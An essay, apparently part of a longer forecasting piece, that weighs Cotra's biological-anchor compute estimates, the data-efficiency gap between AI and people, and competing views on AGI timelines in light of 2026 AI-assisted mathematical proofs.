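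1. A brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second.
2. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds.
3. Multiplying these gives 10^24 operations.
4. Cotra multiplied by 1,000 because she expected machines to be less efficient than brains, which gives 10^27.
5. She then ruled out very low totals, which raised the median to about 10^28.

The fourth step uses the data gap. One of Cotra's reasons for the factor of 1,000 was that many models already needed orders of magnitude more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Another was that human-made devices tend to take far more energy to build and run than their natural counterparts.

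She gave the anchor only 5% weight. The raw 10^24 operations would have cost about $10 million in 2019, and she reasoned that some rich company would already have built transformative AI if it were nearly that cheap.

The table compares the anchor with estimates for real models, mostly from Epoch AI, which labels its Claude Opus 4 figure speculative.

| Computation | FLOP | Multiple of a brain's 30 years |
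|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar (2019) | 10^23 | 0.1 |
| Brain, 30 years | 10^24 | 1 |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 1 to 4 × 10^25 | 10 to 40 |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |
| Anchor after step 4 | 10^27 | 1,000 |
| Anchor's final median | 10^28 | 10,000 |

Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run and estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run would pass 10^28 operations around mid-2027. The biggest data centre on its list has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If these ran at 40% of their top speed of about 10^15 operations a second, they would do thirty years of a brain's computation in an hour.

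Years ago, the computation used to train models passed 10^24 floating-point operations, the raw estimate for a brain, without setting off anything like an Industrial Revolution. As Cotra expected, that much computation has not been enough with the methods developers have used.

Her final figure is harder to check because it assumes the methods of 2020, and better methods have since made each operation more useful. Cotra assumed this efficiency would improve by about 30% a year. *Astral Codex Ten*'s *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives a later estimate of 200% a year. Efficiency that triples every year grows 243-fold in five years, so Grok 4's training would count as about 1.2 × 10^29 operations in 2020 terms. That is twelve times the anchor's median, which makes the anchor look too low. At Cotra's rate, the training would count as about 1.9 × 10^27 operations, a fifth of the median,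 and the anchor would look untested.

This rate also affects the forecast date more than the details of the brain comparison do. Cotra's combined anchors gave a median date of about 2050. Tom Davidson's 2023 update, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, gave 2043. The same model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's growth figures.

### Would a better algorithm be cheap to run?

Byrnes rejected Cotra's factor of 1,000 in his 2021 essay. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks. Once developers understood that algorithm, their machines should need about as much data as people do, so the data needs of current models would be irrelevant. He also thought Cotra had counted inefficiency twice, because the figure of 10^15 already expresses the brain's activity as operations on a chip.

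He thinks the true factor could be well below 1, because a computer can skip the biology. For example, thirty neurons might produce a repeating rhythm by passing activity around a loop. A programmer could simulate all thirty, or write one line of code that calculates a sine wave.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that such an algorithm exists, and calls it a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His evidence is the human cortex, which has a fairly uniform structure and has let people learn everything from farming to rocketry. He guesses that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can figure out new kinds of work as people can, will need about one gaming graphics card, even to train from scratch.

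As part of his case, he estimates in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good gaming graphics card.

He also expects training to take a thousandth of the computation that language models used in 2022. A thousandth of PaLM's training computation, for example, would be 2.5 × 10^21 operations, or one four-hundredth of Cotra's raw figure for a brain. A powerful gaming card running at full speed, about 8 × 10^13 operations a second, would need about a year to do that many.

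If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once the method was known, and governments would gain little from watching large data centres. He expects the new method to surpass people in nearly every field within two years of seeming irrelevant to AGI.

The data gap supports only part of this. In *More learning, less data*, the AI researcher Albert Gu also infers from human learning that a more data-efficient method must exist, though he allows that the difference may lie in the architecture or the learning goal rather than the algorithm. But a method that needs little data can still need a lot of computation, as with the models that made 960 passes over the same text. Byrnes's low estimate rests mainly on his view of what the brain computes, so someone could agree with him about the gap and still expect AGI to need a data centre.

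Knoche argues in a June 2026 LessWrong post that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons between experienced people and untrained networks. He thinks developers can close much of the rest with familiar methods, including learned models of the world, replay and generated data, but that these save data mostly by using more computation on each example. He doubts that anyone could train an AGI with less than a thousand times the computing budget of the best consumer graphics card.

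On this view, limits on large-scale computing would remain useful. Knoche is less sure about running a finished model, which might fit on a gaming card even if its training did not. He doubts that such a model could improve itself much on the same card, because continued learning would also take a lot of computation.

His argument is a good reply to anyone who treats the gap as proof that there is an algorithm that needs little computation, but it can't rule one out. He surveys only known methods, and an undiscovered one might reduce both data and computation. He may also be too confident that known methods will close the rest of the gap, since the largest reduction in data so far for models trained from scratch on text is about thirteenfold.

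### Does slow learning put AGI far off?

Yarrow Bouchard also believes that something is missing but draws a very different conclusion. In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), Bouchard defines general intelligence as the ability to learn quickly from little data and puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000.

The main example is AlphaStar, which Bouchard says practised StarCraft II for 60,000 years. Bouchard generously allows a professional player 23 years of practice, which makes people over 2,500 times faster at learning the game. With the estimate of 13,300 years for AlphaStar, the ratio would be just under 600. The argument doesn't depend on which estimate is right, because its main point is that developers can't make up for slow learning by supplying more of everything.

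One reason is the electricity required. Bouchard cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that another increase in reinforcement learning for language models, as large as the one developers had already made, would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. Another reason is that the data often don't exist. Psychotherapists rarely record sessions because of privacy, and business negotiations happen in private. Data also go out of date where conditions keep changing. A StarCraft professional may adapt to an unfamiliar strategy after losing a few games, but AlphaStar's parameters stayed fixed after training.

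These are good arguments about what current training methods can't easily achieve, but they don't show how long it will take to find better ones. In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025), Bouchard lists six missing abilities, including continual learning and data efficiency, and says nobody can tell whether AGI is 30 or 120 years away because basic science is unpredictable. That uncertainty is hard to reconcile with near-certainty that AGI won't arrive in the next seven years, since an unpredictable discovery can also come early. Byrnes, who agrees that current methods won't lead to AGI, guesses 5 to 25 years.

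AI might also make the discovery. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that today's methods would need huge amounts of data to automate the whole economy. It argues that companies could first automate AI research, where they can observe the work closely and create their own training examples, and then have the automated researchers invent a more efficient learning algorithm. A learning algorithm tends to work across subjects, even though a network trained on one subject often fails on others. The same algorithm learned both chess and Go, for example.

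Forethought expects the data gap to slow this process. Models understand current AI methods partly because people have written millions of explanations and examples of them. If an AI invented a new method, no such literature would exist, so the next model might understand the method poorly until other models wrote some. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax" and thinks it would delay progress but not stop it from accelerating.

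That conclusion depends on AI becoming good at research before it becomes efficient at learning. Patel describes the same plan in *The data black hole at the center of AI* and leaves open whether it would work.

### When wasteful training pays

Patel believes the gap is real and very large, but that companies can still profit from wasteful training by spreading its cost over billions of uses. In simple terms, automating a task pays when

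training cost ÷ number of uses + cost of each use < what a person would charge

Suppose it costs $100 million to teach a model a task, $1 to run it once and $50 to have a person do the task instead. The company breaks even after about 2 million uses. For a common task that could take days, but for one that comes up 10,000 times a year it would take about 200 years. If the model needed only a hundredth of the data, and the cost of teaching it fell in proportion, the rare task would pay for itself in two years. (All these figures are invented.)

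So the data gap may affect which jobs AI takes over more than whether it takes over any. Knoche similarly thinks AI could automate many jobs quickly even if it always needed 100 times as much data as people. He thinks people would then keep an advantage where automation costs more than their wages and the work changes faster than developers can retrain a model.

Patel would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI makes their work more valuable. Growing demand would fit his account, but it wouldn't show that AI's slow learning was the reason, since cheaper software can also increase demand for the people who make it.

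Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, which he also attributes to the importance of data. A rival can collect a model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but can't copy the details of its training that way. If he is right, a company that relied on data for its lead would struggle to keep it, while one that found a better learning algorithm might stay ahead for longer.

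### What the proofs of 2026 change

Bouchard asked in 2025 why language models, after producing trillions of tokens, had not come up with one correct new idea in any academic field. Bouchard doubted that even a million times more data and computation would change this.

Within about a year, models had produced many such ideas. In October 2026, OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They wrote that the method's main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking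 wine in my kitchen*.

Nothing suggests that these models learned from a human amount of text. The results therefore refute the claim that a learner that needs vast amounts of data can't produce original work. They also weaken Bouchard's claim that such a system can't do research, at least in mathematics and the theory of algorithms. The results support Patel's view, because wasteful training evidently didn't prevent very valuable work.

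They also count against part of Byrnes's account. In 2025 he expected language models to remain research aids, like search engines or programming software, rather than become autonomous researchers. The network algorithm is hard to reconcile with that. He had also used the Riemann hypothesis to explain why a simple theory of intelligence might remain undiscovered despite huge rewards for finding it. That comparison still works, since mathematicians went more than 160 years without solving the problem, but AI may now shorten the search for such a theory as well.

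Mathematics suits a learner that needs a lot of practice unusually well. It has a large written record, and a computer can check many proofs, so developers can generate problems and grade the attempts without waiting for real-world results. Therapy and negotiation have neither advantage. A therapist may wait months to learn whether a treatment helped, and even then can't be sure what would have happened without it.

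*35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* asks whether learning to drive, settling into a new job and finding the trick to a hard mathematical problem all use the same skill. The proofs are evidence about solving mathematical problems. Byrnes's test is more relevant to settling into a new job. The test is whether an AI could found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, which would require it to keep learning from customers, employees and its own mistakes for years.

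The strongest recent evidence on how quickly models learn comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that the best models now finish in fewer actions than people. This weakens Bouchard's claim that AI can't adapt to new situations from little data. But the games are short and respond immediately to each action, and a model can keep what it learns in its notes. Neither the games nor the proofs show whether a model could learn an undocumented job as quickly as a new employee. An employer could test this by giving both the same instructions, records and feedback for six months, and counting how many cases each needed before it could work unsupervised.
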